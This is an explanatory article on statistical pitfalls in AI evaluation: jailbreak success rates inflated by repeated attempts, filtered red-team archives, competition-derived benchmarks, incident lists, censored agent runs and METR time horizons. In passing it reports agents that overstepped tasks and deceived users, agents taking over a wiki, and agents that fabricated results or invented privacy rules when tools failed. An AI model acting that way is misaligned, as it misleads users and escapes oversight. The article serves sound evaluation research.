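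Logging the total number of attempts would be enough in this example, but not when goals differ in difficulty. Suppose attempts succeed half the time on 50 goals and 1% of the time on the other 50. One attempt at each goal would have an average success rate of 25.5%. With up to 392 attempts per goal, testers would meet about 99 of the 100 goals. Dividing those 99 successes by all the attempts gives only 2%, because the easy goals need about two attempts each and the hard ones about 98. To recover the 25.5%, an evaluator needs the number of attempts for each goal.

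Judge errors build up in the same way. A judge that wrongly calls 1% of harmless replies harmful will record a false success on 63% of goals if it reads 100 harmless replies for each. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B. With one reply per request, all three judging methods gave a success rate of zero. With 100 replies per request, a search for refusal phrases gave 100%, a trained classifier gave 80%, and a language model acting as judge gave 50%. One of the researchers read the replies informally and put the rate at about 42%. Repetition probably did produce harmful replies to a large minority of the requests, but much of the refusal-phrase search's 100% came from counting incoherent text as success.

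### When two success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that can be meaningfully compared, which they don't if attempts are counted by different rules, even if the judge is perfect. Each rate must also be a valid measurement of its quantity, a condition that fails when a judge's error rates differ between models.

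Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a 2023 study in which Huang and colleagues reported an 89% success rate for their own attack method on Llama 2 13B and 31% for an established rival. Huang and colleagues generated 392 replies to each request with their own method and graded the one that a scoring model ranked as most harmful, but they generated only one reply with the rival. The 89% therefore estimates the chance that at least one of 392 replies is harmful, while the 31% estimates the chance that a single reply is. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the rival 392 chances too.

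They then ran their own test with 100 requests and 49 combinations of generation settings, drawing 49 replies per request under each combination. The chance that a single reply succeeded stayed near 20% under most settings, but the chance that at least one of the 49 succeeded rose as the settings made the model's output more random. This can happen because the same 20% average can come from different success rates across requests. If 20 requests always succeed and 80 never do, drawing 49 replies to each still gives successes on only 20 requests. If all 100 succeed a fifth of the time, it will almost certainly give at least one success on every request.

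Their third example is a large comparison of 17 attack methods, in which each method had about 50 chances per request but the unmodified requests had only one. The reported success rate for unmodified requests on Llama 2 7B was 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues also gave these requests 50 chances, at a highly random setting, the rate rose to 83%. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88%, and most had scored below 60%. The 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable because the judges differed, but most of the best method's apparent advantage may have come from the extra chances. Neither figure is a good measure of danger, because some of the "harmful" requests were innocuous, such as one asking how subscriptions to adult websites work.

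Researchers can rarely correct such comparisons afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough for their case study.

Changing the number of attempts can also reverse the ranking of attack methods. Nguyen and colleagues compared two methods on Vicuna-7B. The first succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 replies per request, and the second on 32% with a single reply. When both had up to five replies, the first fell to 16% and the second rose to 66%. The number of replies may not explain the whole reversal, because the first method also went from five parallel searches to one. The researchers used only 50 requests and didn't repeat the full experiment.

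Two papers that name the same dataset may also have tested different goals. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) found papers that tested as few as 40 prompts from larger public datasets. Researchers had often chosen a subset to save money or focus on harder cases, and many documented the choice poorly or not at all.

### Re-running the successes

Suppose a red team has 900 weak attack prompts that each succeed 5% of the time and 100 strong ones that each succeed 60% of the time. The team tries every prompt once and keeps only those that worked.

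| | Weak prompts | Strong prompts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts tried | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Expected successes, which the team keeps | 45 | 60 | 105 |
| Expected successes when the team re-runs the kept prompts | 2.25 | 36 | 38.25 |

Every prompt in the archive has a recorded success, so the archive shows a success rate of 100%. If the team runs the same 105 prompts again on the same model, about 36% will succeed. The average success rate over all 1,000 prompts is 10.5%.

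The re-run rate is far below 100% because many of the kept prompts were lucky. It is above 10.5% because strong prompts were more likely to enter the archive. The covariance formula for the selection gap, applied to the outcome of the second attempt, gives

re-run rate = average success rate + variance of the success rates / average success rate

Here the re-run rate is 0.105 + 0.0272/0.105 = 0.364. If all the prompts had been equally strong, the variance would have been zero and the re-run would have given 10.5%.

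A developer who ignores this can credit a patch with a drop in success rate that is due to chance. Suppose the developer installs a patch that does nothing and then reruns the archived attacks. The success rate falls from 100% to 36%, as if the patch had blocked almost two thirds of them. Rerunning the attacks on the unpatched model would also give 36%.

The number of attempts behind an archive also affects how reliably its prompts work. If the team had tried each prompt up to 20 times and stopped at the first success, it would have kept about 677 prompts, mostly weak ones, and only 13% of them would work on a re-run. If it had kept only prompts that worked twice in a row, it would have kept about 38, and 57% of them would work on the next attempt.

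Dziemian and colleagues re-ran 2,679 successful attacks from their competition, and many failed against the same model they had originally beaten. For the Claude and GPT models, and for some weaker ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least 50% of the re-run attacks succeeded again.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied whether optimised attack prompts succeed consistently. They tested four methods on five open-weight models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points, and for one method it fell from 96% to 80%. The fall disappeared when they set the judge to give the same verdict every time, so it shows that judges are inconsistent. It doesn't show that the prompts themselves stop working, so it isn't evidence of the re-run effect. The precision of the result is unclear, because they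 mention a test set of ten prompts in one place and 1,000 in another.

### The 2023 DEF CON exercise

In August 2023, visitors to the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas attacked chatbots from several companies in a points contest with 21 challenges. Participants could submit a conversation for grading if they thought it had met a challenge. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give initial totals of 2,244 users, 17,469 conversations, 6,384 submissions and 2,702 accepted submissions.

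Accepted cases are 15.5% of conversations and 42.3% of submissions. The slides list the acceptance rate for submissions as 45.39%, which doesn't match their counts. The organisers don't explain the difference, but the rate would match if graders had not yet reached about 430 submissions.

Participants never submitted 11,085 of the conversations. Many must have been failed attempts, but submission also depended on what participants noticed. Several challenges asked them to draw out false information about law, politics or economics. Someone who believed a false answer had no reason to submit it, so the accepted cases may underrepresent the most convincing errors.

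AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, an account by one of the organisers, reports that accepted submissions averaged 8.68 turns, compared with 10.29 for all conversations. This difference is weak evidence about whether length helps an attacker, because people can stop once they succeed and may keep going while they are failing. A reader who saw only the accepted submissions might still conclude that short conversations are more dangerous.

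The totals estimate how often these volunteers produced an accepted case on the challenges they chose. That rate depends heavily on their choices, because the most popular challenge attracted 2,350 conversations and the least popular 191. It also depends on their skill. The three winners had 58 of their 72 submissions accepted, or 81%. The data can't estimate how often ordinary users meet these failures, because the participants were trying to cause them. Without a count for each person, the data also can't show what share of participants succeeded.

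### When a competition becomes a benchmark

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a larger competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, caused the agent to break a policy. The paper reports a higher overall success rate of 12.7%, probably in large part because it divides by user sessions, which can contain several attempts. The rate is 100% when counted by goal, because attackers made every model violate every policy they targeted.

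The competition's full counts can support only rough comparisons between models, because attackers chose where to spend their effort and learned as they went. The organisers warn that OpenAI's o3 joined late, which may have inflated its attack success rate. By then, participants had already had time to practise on the other models.

The organisers turned the successes into a benchmark called ART. They applied a stricter automated judge, then sampled up to five successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario. This left 4,700 attacks, close to the maximum of 4,840, so models that attackers rarely broke contribute almost as many attacks as models they broke often. When run against 19 models, these attacks caused violations in 20% to 60% of scenarios on the first query. By the tenth query, they had caused violations in nearly all scenarios for most models.

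ART can measure how well a new model resists a fixed set of attacks that have worked before, but a developer could block all 4,700 of them and still have a model that is vulnerable to a new one. ART leaves out more than 1.7 million failed attempts, so it can't be used to estimate the chance that a new attacker succeeds.

Dziemian and colleagues built a benchmark in the same way from their later competition, and published enough detail to show the effect. Each of its 2,679 attacks had succeeded against at least one model, so every model had a higher attack success rate on the benchmark than in the competition. The rate rose from 0.5% to 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 8.5% to 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The order of the most vulnerable models also changed, as it did in the filtered archives of Models X and Y. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the most vulnerable by a wide margin in the competition, but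 Qwen3 VL (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%) overtook it on the benchmark.

The sampling rule may have contributed to this. With a limit of nine attacks per model and scenario, the benchmark could include at most 369 of the roughly 1,700 successful attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it includes 44 of the roughly 60 that succeeded against Opus 4.5. Those 44 also worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, so including more attacks like them would have raised the other models' scores.

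These attacks are biased against the models they first beat, just as one practitioner's prompts were biased against the chatbot that had failed on them. Gemini 3 Pro was not in the competition, and only 16% of the benchmark attacks worked on it, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the worst case for this bias, all 369 possible attacks that had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro are in the benchmark and all of them worked on it again. Excluding them would still leave Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate at about 36%, and Gemini 3 Pro's could be at most 19%. The newer model does resist these attacks better, though nobody in the competition could design attacks for it.

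### Published incident lists

Companies and researchers also publish lists of cases in which AI agents misbehaved outside a contest. OpenAI had published 19 by 16 October 2026, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. A case reaches such a list only if someone notices it, recognises it as an incident and decides to publish it:

published cases = agent runs × incident rate × share detected × share of detected cases published

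Even if we knew the number of runs, 19 published cases could correspond to very different incident rates. If OpenAI detected half of its incidents and published half of those, there were 76 incidents. If both shares were 10%, there were 1,900. These shares are hypothetical, and readers of the list cannot estimate the real ones.

A rising count of disclosed incidents may mean that a company is looking harder. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was introducing a new process for staff to report safety issues, which could lengthen the list without any change in the agents. The list at any date is also likely to be missing recent cases, which can make the latest months look safer than they were. According to Forlini, OpenAI did not discover or disclose two incidents that it rated "critical" until months later.

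One earlier episode became public only because outsiders found it. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki, and rebuilt deleted pages from its edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that existing US transparency laws would not have covered these events.

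Independent catalogues also include only incidents that someone detected. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and showed some deception. None of the agents took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from its logs. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue. For the same reason, we can't use the catalogue to estimate how rare such behaviour is or what share of all incidents involve deception.

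Comparing companies by the length of their lists is even less informative, since a company with no monitoring or disclosure would have an empty list. Calculating a rate would require at least the number of runs and the share that someone checked. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) addresses part of the problem by recommending what incident reports should contain and what developers should keep for investigators.

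### The case for keeping only successes

Many red teams are trying to find out whether a failure can happen, not how often it does. If a developer believes that a medical agent will never reveal another patient's records, one verified transcript of it doing so disproves that, however many attempts it took. The developer can also use the transcript to find the cause and start fixing it. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of work from their criticism, describing it as a type of "existence proof".

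Successes can also reveal that several products share a weakness. Dziemian and colleagues searched the successful attacks in their competition for near-copies and found a group of 63 that worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. The developers of those models could act on this finding without knowing how many similar attacks had failed. Storing millions of failed attempts costs money, and reading them takes time that a small team might better spend fixing weaknesses.

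A team can also measure some rates without the discarded records. It can run each kept prompt many times to learn which flaws appear reliably and which were flukes, then repeat the test after a repair. Running the 105 kept prompts in the example this way would separate most of the 60 strong ones from the 45 weak ones.

An absence of successes means little without a count of attempts. If 300 independent attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that the success rate per attempt is below about 1%. If there were only ten independent attempts and all failed, we can say with the same confidence only that the rate is below about 26%. A team that keeps only successes will have an empty log in both cases.

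In a later DEF CON contest, contestants had to show that a model misbehaved more often than its published documentation indicated, and the top tier required hundreds of samples. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an account by the participant who won the prize for best single submission. The winner submitted 20 prompts that got the model to give false legal information, with success rates for individual prompts, and the developers added a warning to the documentation. The winner had kept prompts that worked well, so these success rates don't estimate how often the model misleads people who ask it ordinary legal questions. The warning was still justified, because there was nothing in the documentation about whether the model was suitable for legal advice.

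## Times and failure rates measured only on runs that lasted

Evaluators sometimes measure how long something takes, such as how many turns of pressure a chatbot withstands before it gives in to a harmful request. Suppose they stop every conversation after 20 turns. If the chatbot is still refusing by then, they know only that it would take more than 20 turns to make it give in. Statisticians call this *censoring*, which means that observation ended before the event and the record gives only a minimum time. Dropping the censored conversations would make the chatbot look weaker than it is, because they are its best performances. Counting them as failures at turn 20 would also understate how long it can hold out.

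A run with no record doesn't provide even a minimum time to failure. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 21 combinations of model and agent software on 240 command-line tasks. They left out 1,197 of the 5,040 runs, which had ended abnormally or never finished, mainly because of infrastructure faults. They then kept only 89 tasks so that they could compare all 21 combinations on the same work. A server is more likely to crash during a long task, so those 89 may be shorter than the other 151. If a log shows that an agent worked for 30 steps without a serious error before the server crashed, an analyst could keep the run and treat it as censored at step 30.

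### The risk at each step

The *hazard* at a step is the chance of failing there for a run that has got that far:

h(t) = P(failure at step t | no failure before step t)

The chance of surviving the first t steps is (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)). To estimate each hazard, an analyst divides the number of failures at that step by the number of runs still under observation. A run censored after step 30 counts in the denominator for the first 30 steps and then drops out. Putting the estimated hazards into the product gives the Kaplan–Meier curve, the standard way to use censored records without assuming when those runs would have failed.

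The hazard at a late turn is the failure rate among only the conversations that lasted until then. Suppose testers hold 1,000 conversations with each of two chatbots, half on hard topics and half on easy ones, and end each conversation at the first harmful reply. Within any one conversation, the chance of a harmful reply is the same at every turn.

| | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure per turn, hard topics | 20% | 5% |
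| Chance of failure per turn, easy topics | 1% | 1% |
| Failure rate at turn 1 | 10.5% | 3.0% |
| Conversations that reach turn 20 | 420 | 602 |
| Failure rate at turn 20 | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Share that fail within 20 turns | 58.5% | 41.2% |

Model N is at least as safe as Model M on every topic at every turn, but its failure rate at turn 20 is higher. Nearly all of Model M's hard conversations have failed by then, so its remaining ones are almost all easy. For the same reason, Model M appears to become safer as conversations get longer. Reaching turn 20 is a post-exposure variable, so comparing the models only on conversations that reach it has the same flaw as comparing them on kept records. The last row avoids this flaw because it counts all 1,000 conversations.

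The timing of failures also doesn't measure the hazard, which is the chance that an agent that has not yet gone wrong does so at a given step. Zhao, Li and their team found that half of 1,184 failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7. This doesn't show that an agent is in more danger at step 7 than at step 20, since fewer agents may have been left to go wrong at step 20. Calculating the hazard would also require including the 610 successful runs in the count of agents still at risk at each step they reached.

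#### A design that follows every run

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, their agents chose whether to keep waiting or to claim the small reward and end the run. They ran 84,540 trajectories with eight models, varying the agent's role, whether it could see what other agents did, and whether it had to question itself before acting. They treated the claim as the event and censored agents still waiting at step 20.

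All but 15 runs produced a valid outcome. Every agent that hadn't claimed was observed for the same 20 steps, so the censoring did not depend on how close an agent was to claiming. Agents claimed early in 14,025 runs, or 16.6% of the total. (The published rate of 17.6% seems to be an average over experimental conditions.) A final success rate would not have shown when agents claimed. About 6% claimed at the first step, after which the risk was generally low, but the models differed. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a nearly flat hazard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite claimed mostly at the start, and Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second period of risk near the end. Telling an agent to play a child instead of an adult multiplied its odds of claiming at a given step by 8.65.

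Bogdanov and colleagues also analysed the agents' stated reasons, but only in runs that ended early. Craving accounted for 43% of the reasons in the first few steps and 16% in the last few, while fatigue became more common. Some of this shift may reflect which models were still failing, because some of the models that failed early gave craving as their main reason throughout. Self-contradiction increased with more elaborate reasoning, from 0.4% of reasons in the least elaborate quarter to 1.9% in the most elaborate. The team takes this as a warning against treating elaborate reasoning as a sign of reliability. However, the comparison leaves out the agents that waited successfully, so it can't show whether elaborate reasoning made an agent more or less likely to hold out.

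### How METR times its tasks

The time horizon, one of the best-known measures of AI progress, depends on a similar choice about people who didn't finish. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. To find it, the team fits this curve to the model's results:

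P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length, h is the horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped function that equals 50% when t = h.

For most tasks, METR paid people to attempt them and set t to the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of all n successful times. For the tasks from HCAST, the largest suite by working time, Kwa and colleagues kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460. They removed failures, attempts at tasks they hadn't selected, and attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools.

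They had two reasons for leaving out failures. Collecting enough attempts to chart success against time for every task would have been impractical. They also thought many people had failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as lacking the expertise or giving up, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. The payment scheme encouraged people to give up, because a stuck contractor could earn more by guessing or moving on to another task.

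Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that keeping only successes makes the ratings too short, especially for long tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeeded. In January 2026, METR published a note by one of the original researchers that makes the same point in terms of censoring. Survival analysis would treat a failure after X hours as evidence that the task takes more than X hours, which would increase the measured task lengths.

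#### Two finishers and two who gave up

Suppose four people try a task. Two finish, in 2 and 3 hours, and the other two give up after 6 hours. The geometric mean of the finishing times is √(2 × 3), or about 2.4 hours.

The simplest survival estimate uses all four people and assumes a constant hazard, λ, of finishing. Someone who finishes after t hours contributes λe^(−λt) to the likelihood, and someone who stops at t without finishing contributes e^(−λt). The four contributions multiply to λ²e^(−17λ), which is largest when λ = 2/17 per hour. The estimated average time is therefore the total hours worked divided by the number of finishes:

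(2 + 3 + 6 + 6) / 2 = 17 / 2 = 8.5 hours

Part of the difference between 2.4 and 8.5 hours arises because METR's 2.4 is a geometric mean and the 8.5 is an arithmetic mean. Under a constant hazard, an arithmetic mean of 8.5 hours corresponds to a geometric mean of about 4.8, so including the two people who gave up doubles the rating when both figures are geometric means.

The 8.5-hour estimate depends on strong assumptions. It assumes a constant hazard, which means that someone who has worked for five hours is as likely to finish in the next hour as someone who has just started. It also assumes that all four people are equally able and that each would eventually finish. Most importantly, it assumes that giving up is unrelated to the time still needed, so that the two who left at 6 hours had the same prospects as anyone else who was unfinished at that point.

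METR's account of its contractors gives good reason to doubt this. If people quit when they saw that a task would take them much longer, those who left needed more time than those who stayed, and 8.5 hours is too low for this group. Their finishing times would then be missing not at random. But if some quit because they lacked the expertise, their hours are a poor guide to how long a qualified person would take, and including them could make the rating too high. A wrong guess after 20 minutes shows little about how long a proper attempt would have taken.

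Whatever their reasons for leaving, the two people would each have needed more than 6 hours. If both would eventually have finished, the geometric mean for all four is above 3.8 hours, with no upper limit. This supports METR's statement about the direction of the change but doesn't give a specific figure to replace 2.4.

#### A contributor's objection

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes this problem in the time ratings for HCAST tasks. People could drop tasks on which they were making no progress, and METR mostly stopped them at eight hours, so the contributor expected the ratings to be at least slightly too low, particularly for hard tasks. In the contributor's example, one task takes 1 to 10 hours and another takes 1 to 100 hours, with every time in each range equally likely. If nobody quits before the eight-hour limit, the successful times for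 both tasks lie between 1 and 8 hours, and both get a rating of about 4 hours, although the true geometric means are about 4.8 and 38 hours.

Including the discarded attempts would show the difference immediately, because 78% of people would finish the first task in time and only 7% would finish the second. The eight-hour limit is less of a problem than quitting, because it applies to everyone regardless of progress. This produces ordinary censoring, which survival analysis can handle, although it can't show how long the tail is beyond eight hours.

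The contributor was more suspicious of the task lengths that METR had estimated without a successful human attempt. Some of these estimates drew on the hours that task writers reported for their own testers, and METR paid both writers and testers more when the reported hours were higher. Any resulting exaggeration would make the estimates too long. However, the forecast hardly changed when the contributor repeated the analysis using only tasks that people had completed.

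#### Which way the time horizon moves

If the ratings are too short, the horizons will be too. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on tasks rated at 2 hours that really take 4. Its horizon should be 4 hours, but METR would report 2. If every rating were too short by the same factor, horizons would still double at the same rate. But the filter probably shortens the ratings of long tasks more, and those tasks matter most for the newest models, so Kwa and colleagues warn that they may also be underestimating the pace of improvement. In its January note, METR considers this a small problem for the long-run trend, because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000.

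Other errors push the horizon up. In March 2026, METR examined the noise in its task lengths and found that 80% of individual human times were within about a factor of three of the true length. Noise has probably exaggerated the longest ratings most, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. One attempted correction lowered these horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere between zero and 60%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that its ratings probably overestimate how long a professional would need in their own job, because the contractors start with no background on the project. It also describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks. The success filter alone therefore probably makes models look less capable, but the direction of the total error is unknown.

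METR also counts a model's failures in its success rate but leaves out people's failures. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing the success rates of models and people at each task length instead. By that measure, GPT-5 was at least as reliable as METR's contractors on tasks of up to 4.5 hours, though its 50% horizon was only 2.3 hours. But the proposal relies on the human failures that METR considers artificial. Kwa and colleagues calculated a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours for the contractors, even though these people were paid to spend up to 8 hours on a task.

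### Why failed runs are longer

Failed runs by coding agents tend to be longer than successful ones. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer, depending on the agent and the benchmark. An evaluator might be tempted to stop any run that goes on too long.

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, tested this on 9,374 runs by 19 agents, nearly all of which had attempted the same 500 tasks. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. They then compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. In that comparison, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs.

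Task difficulty confounds the first result, because hard tasks take more steps whether or not the agent succeeds, and agents fail them more often. This links length to failure even without selection, and few runs were missing from the data. Recovering discarded runs can correct bias from selection, but here it would only have given a more precise estimate of a misleading association. The second comparison removes differences in difficulty but introduces differences between agents. A stronger agent may read more files and run more tests, so it takes longer and succeeds more often. Mehtiyev and Assunção therefore don't conclude that longer runs cause success, and they advise against using length alone to detect failure.

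Comparing repeated runs by one agent on one task removes both kinds of confounding. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset with ten attempts per task. It measured how often a predictor gives a failed run a higher risk score than a successful run of the same task, where guessing would score 0.5. A predictor that used only the length of the run so far scored 0.502 to 0.503 after one to ten turns, so early length was almost useless for telling which attempt would fail. The researchers had excluded runs above 16,000 tokens to save memory, so the result may not hold for longer runs.

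Selection can again affect the results when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues test predictors later in a run. In a larger dataset, 79,929 runs were long enough to test at turn 2 but only 35,554 at turn 20, and the score for a predictor that used the agent's behaviour rose from 0.517 to 0.653. Prediction might get easier as a run unfolds, or the runs that last might be easier to predict. To separate these explanations, the researchers followed the same 63,657 runs, all of which reached turn 10, and the score still rose from 0.509 at turn 1 to 0.598 at turn 10. Changes in which runs were present can't explain that rise, but they could explain some of the further rise by turn 20, when more than half of all the runs had ended.

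## Detecting selection in an archive

Most of the distortions described so far are visible only because someone still had a count of the discarded records or knew something about them. An evaluator who inherits an archive may have less information. They may still have the number of runs started, the lengths and topics of the discarded records, or a reason for each exclusion, but sometimes they have only the records that someone chose to keep.

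### Counting records at each stage

The cheapest check is to count the records at every stage, separately for each model and condition. Suppose testers start 1,000 runs on each of Models A and B:

| Stage | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Finished | 820 | 990 |
| Graded | 810 | 810 |
| Stored | 800 | 800 |

Both archives hold 800 runs, but the runs in them may be quite different, which a comparison of only the last row would miss. For Model A, 180 runs never finished, so its archive is probably short of long or difficult tasks. For Model B, the grader returned nothing usable for 180 runs, so its archive is probably short of whatever kind of answer confuses the grader.

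Companies that test changes to their websites have a standard way of deciding whether such a difference in counts could be chance. In an A/B test, they show each user one of two versions at random, then compare how the two groups behave. If the groups in the final data are not in the proportions that the company configured, the experiment has a sample ratio mismatch. The usual check is a chi-square test:

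χ² = sum over all groups of (O − E)² / E

O is the number of records observed in a group, and E is the number expected, which is the total multiplied by the group's planned share. Suppose a company assigns conversations to two system prompts in equal shares, and the archive holds 5,200 conversations under one and 4,800 under the other. Then E is 5,000 for each, and χ² = 200²/5,000 + 200²/5,000 = 16. With two groups, chance alone produces a value at least that large about once in 16,000 experiments. The ratio alone is not enough to detect selection, because an archive with 52 and 48 conversations would have the same ratio but a χ² of only 0.16, and chance often produces a value that large.

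Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* describes a platform that runs this test before showing anyone an experiment's results. An experiment fails if its p-value is below 0.0005, which for two equal groups means a χ² above about 12.1. Even with this strict threshold, about 6% of the company's A/B tests failed in one analysis. A team at MSN increased the number of cards in an image carousel from 12 to 16 and was surprised to find that users engaged with it less. The experiment also failed the test. Some users had engaged with the longer carousel so much that a bot-detection algorithm mistook them for bots and removed them from the data. After the team corrected this, the results showed that users engaged more with the longer carousel.

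An evaluator can often find the cause of a mismatch by repeating the test within segments, such as one topic, language or grader at a time. Microsoft also suggests repeating it without the condition that selected the records. If the groups match before the retention rule is applied but not after, the rule is probably the cause. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) explains that the ordinary chi-square test is designed for a single look at the data. A team that checks its archive every morning with this test will eventually get a false alarm, so it needs a sequential test that allows for repeated checking.

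The test is most useful at stages where the exposure shouldn't affect which records are kept, such as storage. In an archive of flagged replies, a more harmful model should have more records. Unequal counts there are a reason not to compare harm rates within the archive, but they don't mean that anything has broken. A purely random loss, like the full disk in the earlier example, would also produce a mismatch, so a mismatch doesn't prove that those rates are biased.

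### Comparing kept and discarded records

An evaluator who knows more about the discarded records than their number can compare them with the kept ones. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, did this for one of their own filters. They were testing whether models do suspiciously well on SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of real software bugs, perhaps because the models' training data included the solutions. They matched 199 benchmark tasks with similar bug fixes from the same projects but outside the benchmark. A model read each bug report and named up to three files that probably needed changing.

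Some issues already named the right file, which made the question too easy. The researchers dropped the 98 of 199 pairs in which at least one issue named the right file.

| | 101 pairs kept | 98 pairs dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the benchmark issue | 172 words | 328 words |
| Share from the Sphinx project | 21.8% | 8.2% |
| Share from the scikit-learn project | 5.9% | 19.4% |
| Share in which both issues were of the same type | 64.4% | 80.6% |
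| Average number of files changed | 3.48 | 2.92 |
| Average length of the patch | 179.6 lines | 174.2 lines |

The difference in length makes sense, since a longer report has more room for a file name. The screen ran before any model saw the issues and removed both members of a pair, so it has little in common with filters that favour one model over another, but it does change which bugs the result describes. After one further exclusion, GPT-4.1 found the right file for 71% of the benchmark issues and 61% of the others, a difference of 10 points with a 95% interval from −3 to 23. Yang and colleagues limit that finding to shorter issues that don't name the file. They ran the models only on the kept pairs, so the difference for the removed pairs is unknown.

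Among the kept pairs, the benchmark issues resembled their matched partners on all ten characteristics checked. This shows that the two groups inside the kept set are similar to each other, but both could still differ from the issues that the screen removed, so the balance doesn't establish that the kept set is representative.

The features most worth comparing are those that could plausibly affect both whether a record survives and how it scores. Patch length was nearly the same in the kept and dropped pairs, so an evaluator who had compared only patch length might have concluded that the screen removed pairs at random. The standardised mean difference (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) is convenient for features on different scales. Unlike a p-value, it doesn't tend to become more extreme just because the archive is large.

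### When errors remove one model's runs

A log of reasons for exclusion can show whether a filter treats models alike. Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, tested what agents do when a tool fails silently, meaning that it reports success but returns an empty list, a null value, an unexplained error code or a fragment of a record. An honest agent would tell the user that the lookup had failed. Singh counted how often agents instead presented the useless data as a real result, which the study calls fabrication, and how often they invented a privacy rule to explain the missing data.

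Each of four models attempted 30 requests with each of the four kinds of failure, for a total of 480 runs. Singh excluded 84 of them, 66 in which the agent looped until it reached a step limit and 18 in which it called the tool incorrectly. If the exclusions had been spread evenly, each kind of failure would have had 21, but the unexplained error code had 37 (chi-square = 16.2, p = 0.001).

Singh argues that this doesn't affect the comparison between models, because the GPT models had no exclusions and the clustering is therefore specific to the Llama models. The premise is slightly off, since the results include only 117 of GPT-4o-mini's 120 runs. More importantly, the comparison is unfair because some models lost many more runs than others. If all four had lost the same runs with the unexplained error code, the comparison would be narrower but still fair. The same chi-square formula gives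 98.6 for exclusions by model (0, 3, 24 and 57), compared with 16.2 for exclusions by kind of failure.

The choice of denominator changes the ranking:

| Model | Runs kept, of 120 | Fabrications | Share of kept runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 120 | 66 | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 117 | 63 | 53.8% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96 | 48 | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63 | 47 | 74.6% | 39.2% |

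Llama 3.1 8B has the highest fabrication rate among kept runs (74.6%) and the lowest among all runs (39.2%). Singh takes the 74.6% as a sign that smaller models are more prone to fabricate, but it covers only the 63 runs in which this model stopped and answered, and those may be the runs in which it was most likely to accept empty data. The 39.2% measures how often a user would receive a fabrication, but it doesn't show that the model is unusually honest, because the model never gave a usable answer in nearly half its runs. A fairer comparison of how the models handle the same failures when they do answer would use only the combinations of request and failure that all four models completed, of which there are at most 63.

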